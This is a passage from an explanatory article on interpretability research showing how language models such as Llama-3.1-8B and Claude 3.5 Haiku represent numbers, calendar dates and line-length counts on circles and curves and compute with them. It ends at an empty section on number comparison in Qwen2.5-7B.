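$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right],$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A single period gives an ordinary helix, on which the numbers go around a circle while moving steadily along a line. With four periods, all the circles share one line. Periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the activations of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, so that period is to some extent an assumption.

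Feucht and colleagues have since also found circles with periods 20 and 50 in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows where 14 lies on each circle and how far it is from 4 and from 15.

| Period | Angle of 14 | Gap between 14 and 4 | Gap between 14 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 288° | 0° | 72° |
| 10 | 144° | 0° | 36° |
| 20 | 252° | 180° | 18° |
| 50 | 100.8° | 72° | 7.2° |
| 100 | 50.4° | 36° | 3.6° |

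A number's position on the circle with period 10 determines its last digit. Its positions on the circles with periods 2 and 5 together also determine it; for example, 4 is the only even digit that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. But 4 and 14 lie at the same point on all three circles, so a model needs a circle with a longer period or the straight line to tell them apart. The circle with period 100 gives every number below 100 its own point, but neighbouring numbers are easily confused on it, as they are on the large circles in modular addition.

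### Evidence that models add with these circles

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of them right. They then removed either the slow waves (those with periods above about 10) or the fast ones from what each type of layer contributed to the answer scores.

Removing the slow waves from the MLP layers cut accuracy to 36%. The model typically missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78% and caused errors smaller than 6. Accuracy stayed at 98% or above when the fast waves were removed from the MLP layers or the slow waves from the attention layers. MLP layers therefore mostly determine the approximate size of the answer, while attention layers mostly determine its last digit. The division is not absolute, since removing the fast waves from both types of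 layer reduced accuracy to 27%.

These filters act on how the layers represent an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent the input numbers. They ran each model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the one the helix predicts for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. In GPT-J, the helix raised the score by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, the nine leading principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial in the first number by 3.09.

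A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This is stronger evidence for the use of order than the weekday patches, because a probe can fit seven weekdays in almost any order, but nine coordinates can't fit a hundred numbers in an arbitrary order. The helix doesn't capture the whole number code, though. It did worse than the principal components on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$.

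Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add by the Clock method from modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads (mostly in layers 9 to 14) copy the helices of the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines, and the helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama than in the other two models.

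### Why different models learn similar number codes

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 are less informative than they look. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found them in every pre-trained model it examined, including word embeddings and non-transformer language models. The same peaks appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often.

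A stricter test is whether a linear probe can recover a number's remainder after division from its vector. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time) on the same ten billion tokens. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 for the remainder after division by 10. The LSTM scored about 0, even though its peak at period 10 was larger.

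Fu and colleagues proved that this can happen. The power at period 10 and its harmonics depends on the distances between the average vectors of ten groups, formed by sorting numbers by their last digit. A probe also needs each group to be compact. Suppose every number sits at its own value on a line. The numbers ending in 5 are then on average one unit further along than those ending in 4. If every number moves to the position of its last digit, so that 4, 14 and 24 all sit at 4, the averages are still one unit apart and the power is unchanged. But a linear probe can read the last digit easily in the second arrangement and hardly at all in the first.

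To find out where the compact groups come from, Fu and colleagues changed the training text in various ways and trained a new transformer on each version.

| Change to the training text | Probe score for division by 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45 |
| Windows of two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers exchanged between passages | 29 |
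| Every number redrawn at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

The peaks remained after every change. The groups therefore depend on the words and other numbers that occur around each number, which favours a statistical explanation. But statistics alone don't explain the groups, because the LSTM, trained on the same text, formed them only after Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let information bypass a layer.

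Training on arithmetic alone can produce the same circles. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, which the tokeniser splits into chunks of three digits. Each chunk of the answer is then a sum modulo 1000, with a possible carry. These models developed clean circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, regardless of the optimiser. When every number and answer fitted into one token, the models did not need modular addition, and the arrangement varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights. Addition in base 15 produced periods of 3, 5 and 15, while base 16 produced no consistent set. In these models, the structure of the prediction task determined the periods.

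In models trained on text, the circles can exist before any layer adds with them. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small from scratch on addition, and it reached only 54% accuracy. When they instead gave it fixed number vectors from the pre-trained model and trained the other layers from random weights, accuracy rose to 100% in each of five runs. This shows that later layers can learn to add using number vectors they did not help form, in which case the use claim would be true and the origin claim false. The experiment does not show that the circles alone made the difference, because the pre-trained vectors contain more than circles.

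### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues asked whether structure in a model's representations implies structure in its computation. Llama-3.1-8B represents months, weekdays and hours on circles, so it might add by moving around them. The model answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions correctly when offsets were at most one full cycle. With offsets of up to two cycles, accuracy fell to 65%, 71% and 71%.

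The model's errors do not fit a rotation around a circle, which would make "four months after November" no harder than "four months after January". Counting January as 1, the model was always right when the starting month and the offset added up to 12 or less, but it was right 55% of the time when they added up to more. It also did badly when asked directly for a sum modulo 12. Rewording the month question to be about a baby's due date lowered accuracy sharply, to 19%.

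Feucht and colleagues then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the starting month, the offset and the answer at the last token. Just before the MLP in layer 18, patching the subspace for the starting month gave the predicted answer in 93% of cases, and patching the subspace for the offset did so in 98%. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while patching the subspace for the answer now succeeded in 85% of cases. For weekdays and hours, the corresponding figures for all three quantities were between 94% and 99%. Since only the MLP lies between the two measurements, much of the combining of the inputs must happen there.

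If the MLP rotated the month circle, the answer should lie on a circle as soon as it appears. Feucht and colleagues looked for this circle in the top five principal components, using the same kind of circular probe as Engels and colleagues. They found the month circle at the month token in layer after layer, but at the last token they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

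### Exchanging activations between sums and months

If the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 before answering February, the intermediate state should also work in an ordinary sum. Feucht and colleagues tested this in both directions by patching in the combined DAS subspaces of the two tasks.

In one direction, they patched from "6+8=" into a month question. They predicted the answer would be February, because 14 is two more than the 12 months in a year. At layer 18, the patched model gave the predicted month about as often as the unpatched model answers such questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, the patched model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

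In the other direction, they patched from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model then tended to output 14 and never output a month. Over 60% of these patches gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Feucht and colleagues suspect that 114 appears alongside 14 because month questions never need a hundreds digit, so the model leaves it unspecified.

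The patches into sums also separated 9 from 21, although both correspond to September, so the patched state held more than a position on the month circle. For month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch still produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had computed the right sum but converted it to the wrong month.

For weekdays, the sums came out four too high, as if Monday were day 5. The researchers do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

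### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons that do the adding. In layer 18's MLP, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, whose output lay largely in the DAS subspace for the answer to an ordinary sum. All the neurons that met the same criterion for months and weekdays were among these 28, as were all but one of those for hours.

The next table gives the percentage accuracy on each task, with offsets of up to one cycle for the calendar and clock questions. The third column shows accuracy with all the other neurons in the MLP set to zero. The unaltered model scored slightly lower on months and hours here than in the first test.

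| Task | Unaltered | Only the 28 kept | Only the 28 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95 | 86 | 24 |
| Months | 81 | 78 | 37 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 90 | 41 |
| Hours | 93 | 81 | 51 |

The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron with period 10 responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and seventeen hours after 16:00, since 16 and 17 have the same last digits as 6 and 7. Each neuron also writes to the circle of its own period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the neurons with period 5 add up to an arrow pointing to position 2 on their circle, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The neurons with periods 2, 10 and 20 do the same on their circles, while those with periods 50 and 100 are almost inactive for this question.

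The design of Llama's MLP helps with adding angles, which requires multiplying information about the two inputs. Each neuron reads the residual stream along two directions, passes one reading through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other reading. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the offset, so these neurons compute products of the required kind. However, Feucht and colleagues did not show that the neurons follow the trigonometric identities exactly.

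Two neurons handle parity. Setting only these to zero moved probability from the right month to its neighbours, which have the opposite parity. This confirms that the short-period circles help separate neighbouring months, which the long-period circles distinguish poorly.

The addition step therefore computes partly with the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, and does not use the month circle as input. For months it also needs longer periods, because 14 (February) and 4 (April) have the same positions on those three circles.

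The evidence for the number circles has a gap. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for each circle on ordinary sums, then used them to steer the model towards a chosen sum on questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers moved to the intended values on average, but only when the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their natural radius. Even then, steering largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from the company that led the study, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

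The study also relies heavily on DAS, which can find subspaces that work through pathways the undisturbed model does not use. DAS guided the choice of which neurons to remove, too. Removing them is still a more independent check, because it inserts nothing from another prompt, and the large drop in accuracy supports the main claim.

### Input, computation and output

Engels and colleagues concluded from their patches that models compute with the weekday and month circles. Their results also fit base-10 addition, because the patches changed the token that names the day or month, and their effect faded before layer 18, where the model adds. A patch that moves August to September on the month circle would change the sum from 6 + 8 to 6 + 9. The model uses the month circle to identify the month and a different set of circles to add.

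| Stage | Where in Llama-3.1-8B | Arrangement | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Month token | Circle of months | Patches in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B change the starting month |
| Computation | Last token, layer 18 | Number circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and longer | Patches between tasks, removal of neurons, amplified steering |
| Output | Last token, from layers 22 to 25 | Circle of months | Steering by Wurgaft and colleagues at layer 28 changes the answer |

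This reading also fits what Gupta and colleagues found for weekdays in the same model. Converting a weekday to a number depends only on which of the seven days it is, so positions between days would serve no purpose. However, Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February, and there is no detailed account of how August becomes 8.

The absence of an answer circle at layer 18 is also less certain than the presence of the sum. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B on month questions with an unstated offset. For example, a conference runs from January to March, which is as long as from May to some other month. The model has to work out the two-month interval before it can answer July. The researchers split the activation at the last token into parts that depend on one of the three given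 months, on a pair of them, and on all three together.

From layers 17 to 18 onwards, the part of the activation that depends on all three months was organised by the answer modulo 12. Removing this part sharply reduced accuracy. When Arora and colleagues kept only this part and the average activation, the model did better than it did without any intervention. This seems to conflict with a state that still separates 9 from 21, which are equal modulo 12.

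Several differences might explain the conflict. The model infers the offset in one task and reads it in the other. Arora and colleagues first subtracted the effects of single months and pairs, which could expose a pattern too small to appear in the first five principal components. Their measure tests whether the activation depends only on the answer month. It would be just as high if the twelve months were in a scrambled order, so a high value does not show that the months form a circle.

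The same experiment also found ordered geometry that the model does not need. The parts for the other two pairs of months, such as March and May in the example, were strongly organised by the interval between the months, but removing either part had little effect on accuracy. Control experiments suggested that two months appearing in the same prompt can be enough to produce this order, whereas the organisation by the answer disappeared when the prompt no longer contained the question.

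### Other shapes and other models

A circle or helix may fit the activations even though another shape describes them better, or it may represent a different quantity from the one the researcher had in mind. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared several shapes at the "=" token of sums and products, using the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had studied. Their results refine the helix account without contradicting it. Whenever the evidence clearly favoured one shape, that shape was either a torus or a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number.

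Kumar and colleagues then removed the directions for related quantities and fitted the shapes again. The evidence for the shape weakened in 81% of the 1,330 combinations of model, layer, quantity and preprocessing, and they classed these shapes as inherited. The last digit of a product, for instance, depends entirely on the product of the factors' last digits, and its shape was always inherited. Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the others (42% and 41% of cases). So an intervention can show that a model depends on certain directions even when the researcher has misidentified the quantity they represent.

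The fitted shapes also accounted for only part of each probe's effect. Across all three models, deleting the directions that a shape occupied lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, while deleting all the directions the probe had found lowered it by 12.6. For addition in Llama, the drops were 2.0 and 6.3 points, which suggests that much of what that model uses at the "=" token lies outside these shapes.

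Feucht and colleagues studied one model and do not assume that others add months in the same way. Number circles matter less in some models than in others. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used DAS to find 22 directions that control arithmetic answers in Google's Gemma4-12B-it. The 11 directions most closely aligned with Fourier features recovered 23% of the full effect, while the corresponding figure in Llama-3.1-8B was 84%.

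Gemma also writes numbers one digit at a time, which makes it harder to separate computation from output. Juan and colleagues divided the 22 directions into nine that determine the next digit and thirteen that the output layer cannot read. They then swapped the values along those thirteen directions between numbers with the same first digit. The model still wrote that first digit, but in 77.6% of cases the second digit came from the other number. Even at layer 43 of 48, part of the number code represented a digit the model had not yet written.

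## Counting characters to break lines in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most complete account of a language model computing with a curve is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published in October 2025 by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. It traces, from the first layer to the output, how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, decides where to end a line of text.

Much of the text that models learn from, such as source code, email archives and court rulings, has a fixed line width. To predict such text, a model must recognise when the next word won't fit on the line. A person can see this at a glance, but a model receives only a list of token numbers, which don't include the tokens' lengths or the line width.

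Suppose the lines are at most 50 characters long and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. A space and "aluminum" would make it 51, so the next token should be a newline. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", and the line would reach only 46. The model therefore needs the number of characters so far, the line width and the length of the word it is about to predict.

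Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku had to infer each width from the preceding lines. By the third line, it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

### The count as a curve

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The count therefore rises steadily along some direction, but Haiku need not store it as a position on a straight line, because a helix also rises steadily along its axis.

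The researchers averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150, and the averages traced a curve. Capturing 95% of their variance required six principal components. In the first three components the curve resembles a helix, and in the next three it twists in a more complicated way.

The researchers had first noticed the character count through individual features, using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten of its features responded smoothly to the count, each over its own range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two were active at a time, and their relative strengths showed where the count fell between them. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features alone gave almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction, so the ten features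 and the continuous curve are two descriptions of the same structure.

Features for higher counts cover wider ranges, so Haiku represents higher counts less precisely than lower ones. The count is also noisy overall, as classifiers trained to predict it exactly had a root-mean-square error of five characters.

### Changing the count inside the model

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the curve's leading components from one early layer. This had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a newline.

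They then changed the count in the aluminum example. They subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for some other count $c$:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{42} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_{c}.$$

They did this in three adjacent early layers and gave the word before "called" a correspondingly smaller count. Varying $c$ changed whether Haiku predicted a newline, even when they restricted the edit to the curve's six dimensions.

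Like the weekday patches, this result shows that later layers read the value, but not that they use its place in the order. The evidence that they use the order comes from the weights of particular attention heads.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Each newline token encodes the length of the line it ends, and the representations of these lengths lie on their own curve. The current token encodes the running character count. Haiku compares the two with attention heads that match a query from the current token against a key from an earlier newline. Gurnee and colleagues call these boundary heads.

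The researchers trained probes to get one direction for each character count and each line width. In the residual stream, each count's direction was most similar to that of the equal line width, but the cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. After the query and key matrices of one boundary head transformed the directions, the maximum similarity was close to 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. The head in effect rotates one curve onto the other, with an offset, so it attends to the newline when the current line is a little short of its limit, at any line width. Another head chosen at random from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

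The weekday circle lacked this kind of evidence. A head that matched each count to the equal width could work with the values in any order, as long as both curves used the same order. Matching every count to a width a few characters larger is harder. A linear map between two six-dimensional spaces has only 36 adjustable numbers, too few to pair more than a hundred counts and widths individually. One map can shift them all because neighbouring values lie next to each other on both curves.

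Haiku needs more than one boundary head because a single head's output can be nearly the same at two different distances from the end of the line. The first head the researchers describe could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20. A second head covers 10 to 20, and a third covers 5 to 15. Each head's output lies almost on a line, but their sum is a curve in two dimensions with evenly spaced values. These two dimensions account for 92% of the variance, and editing the activation within them changed whether Haiku predicted a newline.

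An experiment that changed only the input text also supports this account, and it avoids the worry that patching creates states the model never enters by itself. In records of changes to code, the marker "@@" can indicate a new place to start counting. When the researchers inserted it into the aluminum text without changing the line's length, heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended partly to the marker, and the model failed to predict the newline. The researchers also tried 180 two-character insertions. Most had only a moderate effect on the probability of a newline, which was 0.79 without an insertion. The few that disrupted it severely mostly came from code, and many of them also drew attention away from the previous newline.

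### Why a single dimension would not work

An attention score is a dot product. If the count and the line width were each a single number, the score could only be their product, possibly after scaling each number and adding a constant. For a fixed width, the score would be a straight-line function of the count, so it couldn't peak a few characters before the end of the line.

For example, the character count and the line width could both lie on a circle, at 2 degrees per character, with the head rotating the count forward by 10 degrees. A line width of 50 lies at 100 degrees. A count of 45 starts at 90 degrees and rotates to 100, so the dot product of the two points reaches its maximum of 1 with five characters left.

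| Line width | Count | Characters left | Product of the two numbers | Dot product after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 1,250 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 0.98 |
| 80 | 35 | 45 | 2,800 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 75 | 5 | 6,000 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 6,400 | 0.98 |

No single threshold on the product of character count and line width would work for widths of both 50 and 80, because an 80-character line with 45 characters left has a higher product than a 50-character line that is already full. The dot product after rotation depends only on the number of characters left, so the same head works for every width.

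As in modular addition, a single circle gives a broad peak. With 25 characters left, the score is still 0.77. Adding circles that turn two and three times as fast, and averaging the three dot products, lowers that score to 0.15. Three circles take up six dimensions, the same number as in Haiku, although Haiku's curve is less regular than this example.

The second reason Gurnee and colleagues give for the extra dimensions, after rotation, is resolution. For 150 counts to be distinguishable on a line, neighboring counts must be some minimum distance apart, so the largest would need a vector far longer than the smallest. Transformers handle such a range badly because they rescale activations to a standard size before each layer. After rescaling, points far out along the same line are almost identical. On a curve that bends through several dimensions, all the counts can have vectors of similar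 length and still be well separated.

The two reasons work best together. A head doesn't strictly need a circle to detect a difference of five characters, since

$$-(i+5-k)^2 = -(i+5)^2 + 2(i+5)\,k - k^2$$

is also a dot product, between a vector computed from the count $i$ and the vector $(1, k, k^2)$ computed from the line width $k$. It peaks at the right place for every width. But for a width of 150, the last coordinate is 22,500, which is just the sort of range that the resolution argument rules out. A circle has the same peak at constant length.

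The rotation argument also applies only because the two quantities are at different tokens. If a head first copied the line width to the current token, a linear step could subtract the count from it. Curves are therefore a good solution for comparing the two inside attention, but a transformer could have solved the task another way.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

The last step is a subtraction of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations about 90% of the way through the model for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next word, from 1 to 15. The averages for the two quantities lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces and bent only moderately.

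The activation for both counts is the sum of their two vectors. It can be pictured as a point on a plane, with the characters remaining as its horizontal position and the word's length as its height. A diagonal line separates the cases where the word is too long from those where it fits, so the next layer can tell them apart with a single linear operation. In the example, eight characters remain. "Aluminum" needs nine with its space, so it falls on the newline side, while "tin" needs four and falls on the other.

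The researchers fitted such a boundary to the averages in three dimensions and tried it on real text. It had an AUC of 0.91, so in 91% of random pairs, a position where a newline was correct scored higher than one where it was not. Part of the error arises because Haiku does not always predict the next word correctly. The researchers also could not explain how Haiku handles words that span several tokens, so the boundary is not a full account of the mechanism.

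### How attention heads build the curve

The running character count doesn't appear in any token, so Haiku has to compute it. It does this mainly with attention heads in the first two layers, which have about four times the effect of the MLP layers. Five heads in layer 0 give an estimate with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers raise it to 0.97.

Each head makes a rough estimate of the line's length in characters from the number of tokens since the last newline. One head in layer 0 attends entirely to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, and during that time it writes a signal for 5 to 20 characters. It then begins to spread its attention over recent tokens. By the time it no longer attends to the newline, about eight tokens have passed, and its default estimate is 40 characters. It lowers that estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises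 it if they are long.

Other heads make the same switch at different distances. In layer 0, each head's output lies almost on a single line, but because the heads switch at different distances, their sum moves first in one direction and then in another, tracing a curve. Heads in layer 1 use this sum as a first estimate and produce a sharper one.

### Packing many counts into few dimensions

Nearby counts on Haiku's curve have similar vectors, counts further apart have opposed ones, and counts further apart still have somewhat similar ones again. A plain helix would not have this pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing, after the oscillations that follow a sharp peak in signal processing. Ringing is how the ripples in the curve appear in a table of similarities between the vectors.

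The researchers explain the arrangement of character counts by the need to fit many counts into few dimensions. Ideally, the vector for each count would be similar to those of neighbouring counts and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy with 150 dimensions. With only a few, the best approximation keeps the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix with the largest eigenvalues. The same calculation produces ripples in word embeddings, but here the matrix describes what the model needs rather than what the text contains.

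A small example shows how ringing arises. Take twelve points around a circle, and ask for a similarity of 1 between each point and itself, 0.5 between neighbours and 0 otherwise. The eigenvectors are again sine and cosine waves, and a wave that goes around $m$ times has eigenvalue $1+\cos(30^\circ m)$. Keeping the constant pattern and the two slowest pairs of waves leaves five dimensions. The similarity of points $g$ steps apart is then proportional to

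$$2 + 3.73\cos(30^\circ g) + 3\cos(60^\circ g).$$

Scaling the result so that each point has similarity 1 with itself gives:

| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity wanted | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best in five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Slow waves can't form a narrow peak, so the similarity falls off gradually, drops below zero and then rises again, as it does in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

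The researchers also produced the rippled curve without eigenvectors, by simulating 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six-dimensional space. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side, a range chosen to match the error of the probes, and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve, and the similarities between its points showed two rings. Narrowing the range of attraction or adding dimensions made the curve bend more. In three dimensions, it resembled the seam of a baseball, a shape that Modell and colleagues had found for colours, dates and years.

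### Which properties of the curve each reason explains

Packing explains the ripples well and fits two other observations. The ringing becomes stronger as Haiku's estimate of the count becomes more sharply peaked from layer 0 to layer 3, as the simulation predicts. A shorter range also goes with less bending: the number of characters remaining, which the researchers examined only for values below 40, needs just two dimensions. This second observation is weaker evidence, because the character count and the number remaining also belong to different stages of the computation.

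Both calculations assume that neighbouring counts are similar, so packing does not explain their order. One reason for the order is that if the count is often wrong by a few characters, it helps for 42 and 45 to have similar effects on later layers, which perpendicular vectors would prevent. Another is that the heads' attention shifts gradually as a line gets longer, so the vectors they build for successive counts are similar to begin with anyway.

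Rotation explains why the curve needs at least two dimensions, and it seems to explain a more unusual property, that a boundary head can slide the count curve along itself with one linear map. Gurnee and colleagues note in an appendix that the curves from the sphere simulation generally don't allow this, so tight packing is not sufficient. But the eigenvector version of packing does allow sliding, because each pair of waves forms a circle, and moving every point one step along the curve rotates each circle. A curve packed this way would suit the boundary heads even if training hadn't selected it for them.

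Neither reason explains why the features' ranges widen, since both apply equally to all counts. The ranges might widen because errors accumulate along the line. This widening is one reason that waves describe the curve imperfectly, although they explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

The use claim is stronger here than for any of the calendar circles, because the weights show how particular heads use the order. The origin claim is also plausible in part. No word in the text states the running count, so co-occurrence cannot give the count a circle as it can for month names. Removing the representation of the count mainly harms newline prediction, so training probably produced it because it lowered the loss on newlines. It is less clear whether the curve has its particular shape because the heads rotate it or because the model has to pack many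 values into little space. Gurnee and colleagues examined a finished model, and separating these causes would require training models in which only one applied.

### The same curve in other models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers have had to look for the curve in other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), a replication by an industry research team, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested several families of open models. The curve appeared in most of them, but it spanned fewer dimensions than Haiku's, with three components capturing 94% to 98% of the variance.

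Differences between models offer evidence about why the curve forms. The GPT-2 models placed at most 20% of newlines correctly, and a linear probe on GPT-2 recovered the character count with an $R^2$ of only 0.36. The much newer Gemma-2-9B placed 78% correctly, with an $R^2$ of 0.87. Size is not the cause, since Pythia-410m placed 64% correctly despite being much smaller than the largest GPT-2. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more. This fits the idea that models learn the count when it helps them predict newlines, but $R^2$ and newline accuracy are only loosely related. Pythia-160m had a slightly higher $R^2$ than Pythia-410m, yet placed only 36% of newlines correctly.

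In the stronger models, the curve made one turn in about 155 characters, which T-Tech notes is close to the width of the lines. PCA alone could produce this match, because the leading components of a smooth curve tend to be waves about as long as the range sampled. T-Tech's results are also correlational. The best evidence that an open model of this kind uses such a curve comes from *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which found that removing three components from Llama-3.1-8B sharply raises its linebreaking error.

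In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) give evidence that the heads' method also appears in another model. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write a sentence of a given number of words ending in a given word. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt, and their combined output grew as the sentence approached that length. As in Haiku, each head was most active at a different distance from the end.

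The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. After two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will be the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the tokens that close the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings, and the model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The keys for target lengths and the queries for current positions lay on similar curves. In two of the three heads, each position best matched the length equal to it, while in the third, positions tended to match longer lengths. The similarities showed the same ringing as in Haiku.

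The researchers searched a large body of text for places where these heads signalled an approaching end, and found the last characters of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. The mechanism therefore looks like a general way of comparing a position with a limit. However, two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study, and the team intervened on the stored lengths without moving the model's state along the curves.

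### Brackets, indentation and tables

Other quantities might not need such a curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, presented in July 2026, Saksham Bassi and Sharvi Tomar looked for similar geometry in two Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They studied bracket nesting depth, Python indentation depth, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number.

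They also gave each attention head a twist score. They measured the distances between the values before and after the head's query matrix acts on them, then subtracted the correlation between the two sets of distances from 1. The table shows the highest score of any head.

| Quantity | Values | Components for 90% of variance | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
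| Indentation | 0–5 | 2–3 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 1–4 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Order of magnitude | 0–8 | 4–5 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Table columns also needed only one component. Bassi and Tomar propose that a quantity has a simple shape when the model can work it out from the current token, and a more complex one when it must combine information from several positions or interpret a meaning. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that most distorted the indentation values kept them in order, but those that distorted orders of magnitude did not, so a large distortion does not always mean an orderly computation.

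The results for brackets and columns are close to the opposite of the curve in Haiku, although the study treats them as a replication of it. Haiku's curve is one-dimensional because a single number locates a point on it, but it bends through six dimensions. The bracket and column values need only one component, so they lie nearly on a straight line. Even that line may be misleading for brackets, because depth 0 stood apart while depths 2 to 10 had almost identical directions. Much of the variance may only separate text outside brackets from text inside them.

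Straight lines for short ranges would fit the packing explanation, since nine columns need less room than 150 counts. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found ripples for rows and columns when they gave Haiku larger tables. But packing can't explain the whole pattern, because orders of magnitude have only nine values and needed more dimensions than bracket depth, which has eleven values.

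The twist score is also a poor test for the mechanism in Haiku. A rigid rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so a head that rotated a count curve perfectly onto a line-width curve would score zero. And because the score uses only the query matrix, it cannot detect whether a head aligns one curve with another.

Bassi and Tomar swapped the three leading components of an activation with those from a token with a different value, then measured how well a probe could still read the original value. For indentation in Gemma-2-9B, the probe's accuracy fell from 95% to 28%, while swapping three random directions made almost no difference. This shows that the information is concentrated in those components. They did not test whether the swap changes the text the model then writes, and they state that their results do not establish a causal role in its behaviour.

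## Comparing numbers in Qwen2.5-7B

Claude 3.5 Haiku compares a character count with a line width by rotating one curve onto another. Deciding which of two numbers is larger could require a much simpler computation, because positions along a straight line are enough to determine their order. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, represents numbers on a curve but compares them largely by their positions along straight directions through that curve.

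Earlier studies had not established what role the geometry plays. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) traced how GPT-2 small predicts that a war which began in 1732 ended in a later year. The model represented the start years in order, but deleting the dimensions that held this order had little effect on its answers. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) often flipped a model's answer about which of two people was born first by pushing an activation along a birth-year direction, but did not examine how the model compares the two years.

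### How the model compares two numbers

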